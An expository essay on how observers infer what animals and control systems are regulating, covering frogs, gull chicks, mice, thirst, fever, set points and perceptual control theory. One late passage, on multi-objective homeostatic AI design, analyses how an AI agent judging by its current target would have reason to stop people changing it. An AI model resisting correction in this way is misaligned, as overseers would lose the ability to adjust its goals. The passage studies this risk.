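Neander's theory has its own version of the problem, because the frog responds to a pattern of light on its retina as well as to the speck that produces it. She answers that selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to specks, and not the reverse. Some critics doubt that this addition is consistent with the rest of her theory, and others think it gives the wrong results for smell. Another worry is that her theory leaves too little room for error, since a frog that swallows a pellet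 has misperceived nothing. The theory does still allow for some mistakes. A frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or its own legs, neither of which is small and dark.

Other philosophers combine these answers or don't pick one. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez proposes something close to "fly", meaning the natural kind whose members tend to be small, dark and nutritious together. Karl Bergman accepts that the signal has no single precise meaning and compares this with ordinary vagueness.

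Neander's answer better predicts what the animal will do. It implies that frogs will snap at pellets and that kimu will walk towards the flag, whereas someone guided by "frog food" or "no snorf here" would expect neither. Experiments can also identify the cue very precisely. Toads treat a long object as prey when it moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but not when it moves broadside. Millikan's answer explains why frogs have the response at all and why a pond full of pellets would be bad for them. Neither answer settles whether getting fed is one of the frog's internal goals. To settle that, an observer would need to know whether the frog changes what it does when snapping stops bringing food.

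### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Selection preserved mechanisms that had, on the whole, led to more descendants in past generations. It cannot adjust an individual animal's behaviour to suit its present situation. The animal runs the mechanisms it inherited, and nothing in it has to represent fitness.

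According to Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, when animals behave adaptively today other than by luck, it is because present conditions resemble past ones in the respects their adaptations depend on. A hedgehog rolls into a ball when threatened, which protects it from a fox but not from a car. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argues that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, including which features of the environment lasted long enough to shape the trait. Counting the offspring of today's hedgehogs would therefore not test that claim.

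The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* applies the idea to human taste. People who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients don't begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, as they would if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness.

A chess program tries to win by executing instructions, but it doesn't follow that an organism tries to maximise its fitness by executing adaptations. In a position nobody has seen before, the program still searches for moves that lead towards a win, while the hedgehog does not search for a way to survive the car. Tooby and Cosmides's claim is only about fitness, so some of the adaptations an animal executes may still be flexible and directed at a nearer goal, such as food. Identifying those adaptations requires experiments that separate the cue from the benefit.

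### Gull chicks and exaggerated bills

Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch on its lower half. Their chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. In 1947 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen began showing chicks models to test whether the presence, colour and position of the patch affected their pecking. He and Albert Perdeck published the work in 1950. They concluded that the sight of the red patch stimulates the chicks' feeding responses, according to a summary by Collias and Collias, who ran a related study on Franklin's gulls.

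Tinbergen and Perdeck also made a "bill" that no gull has, a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end. Chicks pecked at it faster than at a parent's bill. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus because it produces a stronger response than the natural one. Hailman (1962), in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, followed this up in another species with models that differed in bill shape: a standard bill, a more pointed one, a rounder one, a very short one, and an extremely long, thin one. Varying one feature at a time lets an experimenter identify which feature the chicks respond to.

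The chicks peck at the striped rod even though it has never fed them. They respond to a few features of a parent's bill, and their response keeps growing when an experimenter exaggerates those features beyond the range of real bills. If the pecking depended on recognising a parent's bill, an accurate copy would draw the strongest response. Nothing in a nest looks like the rod, so preferring it did chicks no harm, and selection did not remove the preference.

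It is less clear why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees its parent's bill from an angle that makes it look thin. Later tests gave this little support. There is some evidence that chicks also choose food that is red, thin or striped with white. If they do, the rod may attract them partly because it looks like food rather than a parent's bill.

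Tinbergen's own figures should be treated with caution. Carel ten Cate, with Bruins and other colleagues, repeated and extended the colour experiments in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009). In a companion history of the study, ten Cate compared the original data with Tinbergen's later accounts and found sizeable discrepancies in the experiment's timing, method and result. A *Nature* news report, quoted in the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), likened the study to an anecdote that became more legendary with each retelling. The textbook story about patch colours is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The case for supernormal stimuli rests on a different comparison, between the rod and an ordinary bill.

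### Mice that cannot taste sweetness

Mice prefer sweet drinks, and in nature sweetness usually means sugar, which supplies energy. The obvious guess is that mice are like the gull chicks, with sweetness as the cue and energy as the function. Experiments can separate the two by using artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but provide no useful energy, or mutant mice that cannot taste sweetness but still get energy from sugar.

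In a common experiment, researchers give a mouse two bottles for 24 or 48 hours and measure how much it drinks from each. That is long enough for the effects of swallowing to influence its choice, whereas a short test that counts licks mostly measures the response to taste. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*, a 2024 review, covers both kinds of test on mice that lack one of the two genes for the sweet receptor. These mice showed no preference for saccharin, sucralose or other artificial sweeteners. In the long tests they still preferred sucrose and glucose, particularly at high concentrations, though less strongly than normal mice did, and sweetness alone cannot explain this remaining preference.

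In 2008, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues had reported a similar result in mice without Trpm5, a channel that taste cells use to pass on the signal for sweetness. The mice still came to prefer sucrose, but not sucralose.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* describes an experiment on how this happens in the brain. On alternate days, sweet-blind mice received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other. The experimenters measured each mouse's preference for the sucrose side. In some of the mice, they had used a toxin to destroy the hypothalamic cells that release melanin-concentrating hormone. One control group had the genetic change that makes those cells vulnerable to the toxin but did not receive it, and the other received the toxin but lacked the change.

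| Sweet-blind mice | Preference for the sucrose side |
|---|---|
| Controls, no toxin | 70 ± 3% |
| Controls, toxin but no vulnerable cells | 79 ± 5% |
| Hormone cells destroyed | 50 ± 7% |

Indifference would produce a score of 50%. Without those cells, the mice no longer learned from sugar's effects after they swallowed it. The evidence is not overwhelming, because one of the two differences from the controls missed the usual 5% threshold after correction for multiple comparisons. According to *Transient receptor potential (TRP) channels as drug targets for diseases of the digestive system*, mice without Trpm5 have other ways of tasting glucose, but calorie-rich nutrients can also act on the brain's reward circuits without working taste.

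*Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that mice are seeking calories. Ordinary mice chose between an artificial sweetener and a 1.5% fat emulsion. They preferred the sweetener at first, but their preference had changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. They also switched to fat when the alternative was sugar with the same number of calories, so calories were not driving the change.

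Taste still affects how much mice eat. In *Ablation of TRPM5 in Mice Results in Reduced Body Weight Gain*, female mice had high-fat food and a chocolate ball in separate hoppers. Normal mice ate 9 kcal of each in a day, while mice without Trpm5 ate 10 kcal of the high-fat food but only 3 kcal of the chocolate. Adding the chocolate raised the normal mice's total from 16 to 18 kcal, but the mutants' total stayed at 13.

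A mouse's choice of drink therefore depends on what it tastes now and on how earlier drinks affected it after swallowing. Unlike a chick that pecks at a painted rod, the mouse can give up an attractive taste for a drink that has a better effect in the gut. But the signals from the gut are also cues. If a substance set them off without nourishing the mouse, we would have to ask, as with the frog, whether the animal is seeking food or the cue that usually accompanies it.

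## Regulated quantities, sensed signals and drives in homeostasis

A thirsty mouse stops drinking long before the water reaches its blood, but it still drinks roughly as much as it needs, and its blood concentration stays within a narrow range. Like the mouse that gives up a sweet drink for a more nourishing one, it acts on cues that stand in for a bodily need. Physiologists can measure the need for water directly, so they can see when behaviour follows the cue rather than the need.

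### From a steady interior to a set point

In 1878 the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that a constant internal environment, meaning the fluids that surround the tissues (chiefly blood plasma and lymph), is the condition for free and independent life. A frog slows down in the cold, but most birds and mammals stay active because their tissues stay warm. The American physiologist Walter Cannon named this kind of stability *homeostasis* in 1926. According to *Situating homeostasis in organisms* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024), he used "homeo-", from the Greek for "similar", because he expected conditions to vary within limits. He put the normal daily range of human body temperature at 36.3 to 37.3 °C, and described a sequence of defences against cold that starts with the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin and ends with shivering.

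The cyberneticists of the 1940s made the idea more specific. In their account, the body compares a measured value with a set point and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. Physiologists then looked for the parts of a thermostat in the brain. In 1965 H. T. Hammel proposed this rule for temperature:

*R* − *R*₀ = α(*T*ₕ − *T*ₛₑₜ)

Here *R* is the body's heat-regulating response, *R*₀ is its resting level, *T*ₕ is the temperature of the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain), *T*ₛₑₜ is the set point, and α gives the strength and direction of the response. Hammel suggested that certain neurons in the hypothalamus supply the set point.

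A steady value is not enough to show that such a mechanism exists. The Antarctic icefish has a steadier core temperature than large mammals do, but Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, explain that this is because it lives in water whose temperature hardly changes. Where an animal does regulate something, an observer needs to distinguish four things:

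| | Thirst | Warmth in a mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity kept in range | Concentration and volume of the blood | Temperature of the body's core |
| Signals sensed | The state of the blood, and water in the mouth and gut | A mixture of core and skin temperature |
| Drive | Thirst | The urge to get warmer or cooler |
| Benefit | Organs keep working and the animal survives | Organs keep working and the animal survives |

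Mitchell and colleagues give a simplified formula in which the sensed temperature is a weighted average of core and skin temperatures. If the core has a weight of 0.8 and the skin 0.2, a core at 37 °C and skin at 33 °C produce a signal of 36.2 °C. If a cold wind then lowers the skin to 28 °C, the signal falls to 35.2 °C, and the animal may start to warm itself although its core has not cooled.

### Thirst before the blood has changed

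Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from neurons in the mouse subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. These neurons promote drinking, and a night without water makes them more active. When the mice could drink again, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and was strongly inhibited within a minute. The mice stopped drinking when the activity returned to baseline. Five minutes after they regained access to water, the concentration of their blood had not measurably changed.

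Several controls narrowed down the cause. Neither the sight of water nor several hundred licks at the spout of an empty bottle had an effect. Cold, dry metal in the mouth quieted the neurons, but metal at room temperature did not. Cold water reduced their activity more per lick than warm water did. Very salty water also quieted them at first, but the effect reversed after about a minute.

That reversal suggested a second signal from further down the digestive tract. To find it, Zimmerman, Huey and colleagues (2019), in *A gut-to-brain signal of fluid osmolarity controls thirst satiation*, put fluid directly into the stomachs of mice. Water began to quiet the thirst neurons after about 105 seconds, again before the blood had changed, and salt solution excited them. Dehydrated mice given water this way did not drink when later offered some, unless the experimenters used light to reactivate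 the thirst neurons. The researchers proposed that satiation has three stages: signals from the mouth track how much the animal has drunk, signals from the gut track how salty the fluid was, and over tens of minutes the absorbed water changes the blood.

An observer who equated thirst with the concentration of the blood would make several wrong predictions. They would expect a mouse to keep drinking for tens of minutes, until it had absorbed enough water, by which time it would have drunk too much. In the 2016 experiments, eating activated the thirst neurons from the first mouthfuls, and their activity levelled off within 15 minutes, before the blood became more concentrated. The observer would instead expect a dry meal to cause thirst only after the food had affected the blood. They also could not explain why a thirsty rodent would lick cold metal.

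However, the observer's prediction would be right over a night without water. This suggests that the mouse regulates the state of its blood but acts on a forecast of it. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026) tested the forecast in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* using sham drinking, in which an animal drinks water that its body does not absorb. Thirst still fell, and the thirst neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes after drinking stopped, in proportion to the amount drunk. The mouth's signal can therefore last much longer than the three-stage account implied. The effect weakened with repeated sham drinking, which indicates that the animals had learned it.

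The examples of the frog and the gull chick left open whether an animal's response to a cue depends on the benefit that usually follows. In the case of thirst it does, at least in part. Water in the mouth reduces thirst because it has previously led to rehydration, and experience can undo this association. This is better evidence that hydration itself guides the system than any number of observations of normal drinking.

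### Hunger that falls before the first bite

Hunger has a similar early signal. In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded from AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that promote eating. In mice that had not eaten overnight, a pellet of food quieted these neurons with a time constant of about 20 seconds, the time taken for roughly 63% of the change. On average, 96% of the change was complete before the first bite. A rubber stopper the size of a pellet had little effect. Peanut butter that the mice could see and smell but not eat quieted the neurons almost as quickly as accessible food, though somewhat less strongly.

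The neurons that make a mouse eat go quiet as soon as it sees food and stay quiet while it eats, so their activity is not a direct measure of hunger. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* offers a likely explanation, in which the neurons send a long-lasting signal that continues to promote eating after they have gone quiet.

Thirst neurons, unlike hunger neurons, drive drinking only while they are active. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice licked a water spout 508 times on average while laser light activated their thirst neurons, against 3 times for controls. An hour of stimulation that ended before the water arrived had no effect on how much they drank. Even a recording from the right neurons therefore needs interpretation, because the same fall in activity can mark the end of thirst but only the start of a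 meal in a hungry animal.

An animal also doesn't need a deficit to begin eating. Mrosovsky (1990), in *Rheostasis*, notes that laboratory rats with unlimited food start new meals with food still in their stomachs. If they have to work for each meal, they eat fewer, larger ones but still maintain their weight. Low blood sugar can make a rat eat more, but only at around 50 mg per decilitre, when the rat is already unsteady on its feet. That response looks like an emergency measure, and experiments that provoke it may reveal little about ordinary meals.

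### Fever moves the reference value

Fever can look like a failure of temperature control because the body is hotter than usual. Lizards are useful for testing this because they regulate their temperature largely by moving, which an observer can watch. In *Fever in the Lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, Vaughn, Bernheim and Kluger (1974) studied the desert iguana, which keeps its body near 38.5 °C when it has a range of temperatures to choose from. In a chamber with one end at room temperature and the other dangerously hot, the iguana moves back and forth. Its body temperatures when it leaves each end show the upper and lower limits it maintains.

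After an injection of killed bacteria, the iguanas moved towards warmer places and their bodies warmed by about 2 °C, according to a summary in *Shrimp (Penaeus vannamei) survive white spot syndrome virus infection by behavioral fever*. A follow-up, *Fever and antipyresis in the lizard Dipsosaurus dorsalis*, found a larger effect in an artificial desert. Nine injected lizards were 2.7 °C warmer the same day, and the next day they averaged 41.6 °C, 4.2 °C above their temperature on a control day.

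The direction of movement distinguishes a raised reference value from a failure to regulate. A lizard that was trying to stay at 38.5 °C and failing would head for the cool end, whereas one whose reference value had risen would choose the warm end even at a body temperature that would normally make it leave. The infected lizards chose the warm end, much as a person with a rising fever shivers and asks for another blanket.

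Kluger and other colleagues then tested whether the heat helps. In *Fever and survival* (1975), they infected lizards with live bacteria and kept them at fixed temperatures from 34 to 42 °C. Warmer lizards were significantly more likely to survive. Temperature regulation still served survival, but during an infection a higher temperature served it better.

This method needs a stable baseline. *When cold-bloods heat up*, an analysis of many such experiments on reptiles and amphibians, notes that sun-basking lizards often choose similar temperatures in the laboratory and the field. Many amphibians may have no comparable preference, so a frog that moves to a warmer spot after an injection could be exploring the chamber or looking for moisture.

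### Rheostasis and allostasis

Mrosovsky used the term *rheostasis* for changes in the level that an animal defends. These changes can be reactive, as in fever, which an infection triggers, or programmed, as in hibernation. Experiments showed that a hibernating mammal still regulates its temperature, but at a much lower level, usually a few degrees above that of its surroundings. Bernard had earlier thought that its surroundings set its temperature. Camels let their bodies warm to nearly 41 °C by day and cool to as little as 34.2 °C at night. Mrosovsky suspected that physiologists had overestimated constancy partly because they studied animals in laboratories, where conditions rarely change.

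*Allostasis*, or "stability through change", is Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer's 1988 term for the broader idea that the body predicts what it will need and adjusts many quantities together. An animal can learn, for example, to release insulin at the sight or smell of food, before any sugar arrives. During arousal, blood pressure rises, more blood flows to the muscles and less to the gut, and stored fuel enters the bloodstream. Someone who measured only blood pressure might think its regulation had failed, when the whole body was preparing for effort.

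Bechtel and Bich argue that much of this was already in Cannon's work, which included a rise in blood sugar among Harvard football players before a game. They think most of the criticism applies to the cyberneticists' narrower version of homeostasis. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, add that the narrower version can mislead doctors by making every departure from a normal value look like an error to correct. Cooling an infected lizard, for example, would restore its usual temperature but lower its chance of survival.

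### Set points and settling points

A change in the defended level can be described as a new set point even if no part of the body stores one. Rats with damage to the brain area where Hammel placed the temperature controller lose some automatic responses, but can still warm or cool themselves through their behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use "set point" only for the threshold at which each response begins, and reject a single target for the whole body. If shivering starts below 36.5 °C and sweating above 37.5 °C, body temperature will tend to stay between the two even if nothing in the body represents a target of 37 °C.

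The physiologist Andrej Romanovsky prefers the term "balance point", meaning the temperature at which all these responses and the flow of heat happen to balance. Kazuyuki Kanosue and colleagues object that any stable temperature would count as a balance point, even if nothing were regulating it. Their objection is stronger for body weight, because researchers dispute whether it is regulated at all.

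On the set-point view, the brain monitors the body's fat and adjusts appetite and energy use to defend a particular amount. On the settling-point view, weight drifts to wherever energy intake equals energy use. Suppose someone eats 2,400 kilocalories a day and uses 30 per kilogram of body weight. Their weight will settle at 80 kg, because 80 × 30 = 2,400. If illness brings them down to 70 kg, they will use only 2,100 a day and regain the weight on their usual diet. An observer would see their weight return to 80 kg as if the body were defending it.

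The person's food intake is more informative. After the illness, a set-point system would raise appetite above its usual level, while in the simple settling model intake stays at 2,400 kilocalories. The two models also differ on the effect of a lasting change in diet. If a daily snack adds 300 kilocalories, the settling model predicts a new weight of 90 kg. With a fixed set point, the person would eat less at other times, or burn more, until their weight returned to 80 kg.

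Animals do compensate to some extent. Mrosovsky describes rats that learned to associate a signal with food. The signal could make them eat when they were already full, but they ate less later, so their daily total hardly changed. Animals that hibernate fatten beforehand and then defend a lower level of fat, which suggests regulation around a set point that moves. But the spread of obesity where rich food is plentiful is hard to reconcile with a fixed set point. Defenders of the set point can reply that the environment has raised it, but this makes their view difficult to test unless they can say in advance when it will move.

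The biologist John Speakman has explored a compromise in which the body resists weight loss below one limit and weight gain above another, while circumstances determine weight between the two. This seems more plausible than either simple view, and it means that a lack of compensation for a small change in weight does not rule out strong regulation beyond those limits.

### Reward that depends on the body's state

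If an animal values water more when it is thirsty, a model of its goals should include its thirst. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed such a model in 2014 and called it *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. In this model, drive is the distance between the body's present and ideal states, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance.

Suppose the ideal water level is 10 and drive equals the distance from it. An animal at level 6 has a drive of 4. Two units of water raise its level to 8 and reduce its drive to 2, so they are worth 2. At level 9, the same two units raise it to 11, which is equally far from the ideal, so they are worth 0. At level 10, they are worth −2 because they increase drive from 0 to 2.

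Now suppose the animal must press a lever for two units of water, at a cost of 0.5 in effort. It presses at level 6 and again at level 8, but not at 9 or 10. An observer who had assumed that water is always worth 2 would expect it to keep pressing, and might conclude that it now has a different goal. But the rule that gives water its value has not changed. The observer left the water level out of the state, and so mistook satiation for a change of goal. (Inferring reward functions from choices raises other problems even when the state is complete.)

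To tell a change in the reference value from satiation, the observer must compare choices made at the same internal level. If the ideal level fell from 10 to 7, the animal would refuse two units even at level 6, where it used to accept them. Measuring the blood may not be enough, because a mouse that has just drunk acts on the level it expects to reach.

Such an animal gains nothing by making itself thirsty in order to enjoy drinking. Starting from 10, it gets a reward of −2 for losing two units and a reward of 2 for drinking them back, for a total of zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward counts for only 1.8, and the total is −0.2. More generally, Keramati and Gutkin showed that with discounting, an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its discounted distance from the ideal state.

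Experiments support the idea that value depends on bodily state. Monkeys work harder for water on days when their blood is more concentrated, according to *A Method for Evaluating Hunger and Thirst in Monkeys*. *Parallels and Overlap*, a review of how the brain's reward system responds to bodily needs, reports that animals that had never tasted a strong salt solution drank it eagerly as soon as their bodies lacked sodium, without having to learn its new value by trial and error. But reducing a deficit can't be the whole explanation of reward, because in Chen and colleagues' experiments peanut butter quieted the hunger neurons even in well-fed mice, which had no obvious deficit to correct.

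### How much feedback can explain

*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series on the blog SlimeMoldTimeMold, tries to explain most of psychology by feedback. It proposes that each drive has its own controller, that emotions are error signals, and that happiness comes from correcting an error. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, agrees that feedback and innate drives are important but thinks the theory uses them to explain too much. He points out that nobody needs one theory to cover both the body's ball-and-socket joints and its blood-filtering kidneys.

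Byrnes's best objection is that if every pleasure counts as the correction of some error, the theory rules nothing out. If we say that eating corrects a lack of food, we could also say that a joke corrects a lack of laughter, and a fine view a lack of fine views. This objection doesn't apply to thirst, because a physiologist can measure dehydration without asking whether the animal enjoys drinking. Byrnes also notes that angry people often look for more reasons to be angry, which a system that reduces an error should not do.

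Byrnes thinks even the AgRP neurons fit the thermostat picture only loosely. Signals from an empty stomach excite them, while signals from a full gut and from body fat inhibit them. Their outputs affect pain tolerance and heat production as well as the motivation to eat. He accepts that this is feedback but doubts that one can identify a definite set point or comparator in it.

Roland Pihlakas wants to use the idea for design. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should have several bounded targets instead of one quantity to increase without limit. A simple version subtracts a penalty for each target:

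*U* = −Σ *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\*)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the current value of the *i*th quantity, *x*ᵢ\* is its target and *w*ᵢ is its importance. Suppose food and water both have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. An agent that adds its supplies together values 10 of each the same as 20 of food and no water. Under Pihlakas's formula, the first scores 0 and the second scores −200. An agent with 10 of food and 4 of water gains 11 points from one more unit of water and loses 1 point from one more unit of food.

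Pihlakas expects such an agent to rest once its targets are met and to have little reason to resist people who change them. It is reasonable to expect rest if the targets stay met without effort, but an agent may work hard to protect them from future disturbances. The formula also doesn't imply that the agent will have little reason to resist. If people are about to change a target from 10 to 5, an agent that judges the future by its present target expects a penalty of 25 and has a reason to stop them. Pihlakas proposes designing the agent to assume that its targets may change, and leaves the details as an open problem. In reply to a similar proposal from SlimeMoldTimeMold, Byrnes argues that even if some developers build modest systems, others will build ambitious ones.

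Pihlakas also acknowledges that an agent that always attends to its largest deficit could waste time running between food and water. Animals face the same problem, and Mrosovsky describes one solution. A mouse eats faster at the start of a meal, as if the first mouthfuls made it hungrier, and this keeps it eating long enough to make the trip worthwhile. An observer who took the faster eating as a sign of a growing deficit would be wrong, because the deficit shrinks as the mouse eats.

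## Finding the controlled quantity by disturbing it

A physiologist studying a thirsty mouse has good reason to suspect that it regulates its blood. An observer of a less familiar system may have only guesses, but can test them by disturbing a quantity and seeing whether something opposes the change. To detect this opposition, the observer needs to know how far the quantity would have moved without it. For a simple feedback system, two equations give the difference between how far the quantity moves with and without opposition.

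### How feedback shrinks a disturbance

The thermostat in the earlier examples was either on or off. Suppose instead that a heater's power rises in proportion to how far the room is below the temperature on its dial. Measure temperatures from that setting, so that 0 means the room is as warm as the dial says. Let *d* be the change that the weather would cause if the heater never responded, *h* the change that the heater causes, and *p* the temperature that results. Then

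*p* = *d* + *h*

*h* = −*Gp*

The first equation describes the room and the second describes the heater. *G* is the *loop gain*, the number of degrees of correction that the heater supplies for each degree of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives *p* = *d* − *Gp*, and therefore

*p* = *d* / (1 + *G*)

Suppose *G* is 19 and a cold spell would cool the room by 10 degrees if the heater did not respond. With the heater responding, the room cools by 10/(1 + 19), or 0.5 degrees. That error makes the heater add 19 × 0.5 = 9.5 degrees of warmth, which cancels the rest of the cooling. The heater does this without measuring the weather, and would respond the same way to an open window.

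A gain of 99 would reduce the 10 degrees to 0.1, but designers cannot raise the gain indefinitely. If the warmth takes time to reach the sensor, a powerful heater will overshoot and the temperature will swing up and down. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken gives a more general version of the equations and notes that a system with a higher gain must respond more slowly to work properly.

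A push may have little effect for reasons other than feedback. A nail can hold something in place, but Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, does not count it as a control system, because a control system draws on a source of energy to keep a variable at its reference value. Marken illustrates a related difference with an example from the psychologist William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, whereas Romeo will find a way over a wall.

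### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers, who developed *perceptual control theory*, made this into a general method. His theory holds that organisms control what they sense, not what they do. A driver on a windy road turns the wheel by constantly changing amounts in order to keep the same view of the lane. On this theory, finding out what an organism is doing means finding out which of its perceptions it keeps steady. Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, describes a test with nine steps, which come down to six:

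1. Guess a variable that the system might be controlling.
2. Predict how a disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, gently enough for the system to cope.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable moved about as far as predicted, try another guess.
5. If it moved much less, find out what opposed the disturbance.
6. Find the sensor that the system uses and block it. If the guess was right, the opposition should stop.

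The disturbance has to be gentle. Kennaway points out that one that overwhelms a control system puts it in a state unlike its normal operation. For example, an observer who held a room at 5 °C by removing a wall would learn little about its thermostat.

In the house with the lamp, opening a window would cool the room and the sensor together, and the heating would soon make up for the lost warmth. That would happen whether the thermostat controlled the temperature of the room or of the sensor. Moving the lamp closer to the sensor distinguishes the two. The lamp should warm the sensor and hardly affect the room, but the sensor stays at 20 °C and the room cools, so only the sensor's temperature passes the test.

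The comparison also gives an estimate of the loop gain, since *G* equals the predicted change divided by the observed change, minus 1. No particular gain separates controlled variables from the rest. A variable closely related to the controlled one, such as the air a few centimetres from the sensor, will also resist most disturbances. An observer should therefore test several candidate variables under several kinds of disturbance and prefer the one that resists best across all of them.

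Powers explains the later steps with an imaginary statue that tilts less than predicted when someone pushes it. If an iron rod is holding it up, the prediction was wrong because it left out the rod, and there is no control system. But suppose the base tilts to oppose every push. When the experimenter covers a nearby photocell, the floodlights come on but the statue still resists, so the photocell is not the system's sensor. The experimenter then disconnects four strain gauges in the base, and a push now tilts the statue, so the gauges are the sensors. The system was therefore sensing the position of the statue's weight, although an observer would naturally have said its goal was to keep the statue upright.

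A researcher can use the test without accepting the rest of perceptual control theory, which makes much larger claims. Powers thought that people have a hierarchy of perhaps ten or twelve levels of control, in which each level acts by setting reference values for the one below. If a variable passes the test, that is evidence that the system controls it, but not that all behaviour works this way.

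### Distance or angle in a tracking task

Marken used a version of the test on a task whose goal seems obvious. Participants moved a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down a screen. They might have been controlling the vertical distance between the two. But the cursor was to one side of the target, so they might instead have been controlling the angle of an imaginary line between them. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target.

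Moving the target could not distinguish the two hypotheses, because it disturbs both the vertical distance and the angle. Marken therefore varied the horizontal separation, which changes the angle produced by a given vertical distance. People should track less accurately as the separation grows if they control the angle, but separation should make no difference if they control the distance. For small errors, the angle is roughly the vertical distance divided by the separation, so if people control the angle, doubling the separation would halve their response to the same vertical error. A gain of 19 would fall to 9.5, and the error left after correction would rise from 5% of the disturbance to about 9.5%.

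Two participants each completed ten one-minute trials, with one easy and one difficult trial at each of five separations from 0 to 980 pixels (about 20 cm). They could not use the mouse to undo a change in separation, so Marken could not simply look for a variable that stayed stable despite it. Instead, he programmed one computer model to control distance and another to control angle, and compared their performance with the participants'.

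Both people tracked less accurately at larger separations. The angle model did too, but the distance model performed about equally well at all separations. On average, the distance model accounted for 51% of the variation in human performance (R² = .51) and the angle model for 99% (R² = .99).

These figures make the result look more decisive than it is. R² measures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the participants', not whether they are equal. The angle model tracked much better than either person at every separation, and Marken had to add random noise equal to 3% of the output range to reduce its performance to theirs. He also tried a distance model that could not detect small vertical gaps and missed larger ones as the separation increased. It matched overall performance as well as the noisy angle model did, but needed four extra parameters instead of one.

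The angle model matched the details of the participants' movements better. At large separations the distance model stayed a constant distance from the target, while the participants and the noisy angle model both wobbled. But a distance model might also wobble if its perception of distance became noisier as the separation grew, instead of acquiring a blind band. The experiment is good evidence against two specific distance models. It cannot establish what people in general control, because it had only two participants, one of whom may have been Marken himself, judging by the initials.

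### How an outfielder reaches the ball

A baseball outfielder runs to where a high ball is about to come down. One possible explanation, described in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, is that the fielder estimates the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, simulates its flight, and runs to the predicted landing point.

In 1968 Seville Chapman showed that a fielder could manage without knowing the landing point. Suppose someone hits a ball straight towards a fielder, and it comes back down to eye level 4 seconds later and 80 metres away. Ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared. After *t* seconds, the ball's height above eye level is 5*t*(4 − *t*) metres, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is 20(4 − *t*) metres. For a fielder standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle of gaze is the height divided by the distance,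 which is *t*/4. It therefore rises at a constant rate. For fielders who stand still elsewhere, it does not:

| Fielder's distance from the batter | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m (the ball will pass overhead) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 m (the ball will arrive) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90 m (the ball will fall short) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The fielder can therefore run back if the tangent's rise is speeding up, and forward if it is slowing down. This strategy is called *optical acceleration cancellation*. Its controlled variable is the acceleration of the tangent, and the reference value is zero. In another proposed strategy, the *linear optical trajectory*, the fielder runs so that the ball's image moves in a straight line.

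All three accounts predict successful catches and similar running paths, so they are hard to tell apart by watching ordinary games. In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (2009), Fink, Foo and Warren altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. People's running fitted optical acceleration cancellation and conflicted with the other two accounts, linear optical trajectory and prediction of the landing point. According to Brown University (2010), Warren thought this contradicted popular models in which people carry the world's physical laws in their heads. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite further evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration even for pop-ups, whose paths can be far from parabolic.

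A more flexible kind of prediction may still be consistent with these results. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that fielders keep updating an estimate of when and where the ball will land, using its visual motion, its size and the strength of gravity. They note that under normal gravity, including in Fink and colleagues' conditions, this model and a generalised form of optical acceleration cancellation predict almost the same movements. They therefore raised or lowered gravity by 10% in a virtual environment.

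Aguado and López-Moliner analysed data from 11 people, who each completed 900 trials. Stronger gravity made people's paths curve more when the ball landed in front of them and less when it landed behind. The predictive model reproduced this pattern, while optical acceleration cancellation did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. But the ball always landed only 3 metres from where people started, it disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and people never found out whether they had reached the right place. They therefore had less opportunity to use feedback than they would in a real outfield.

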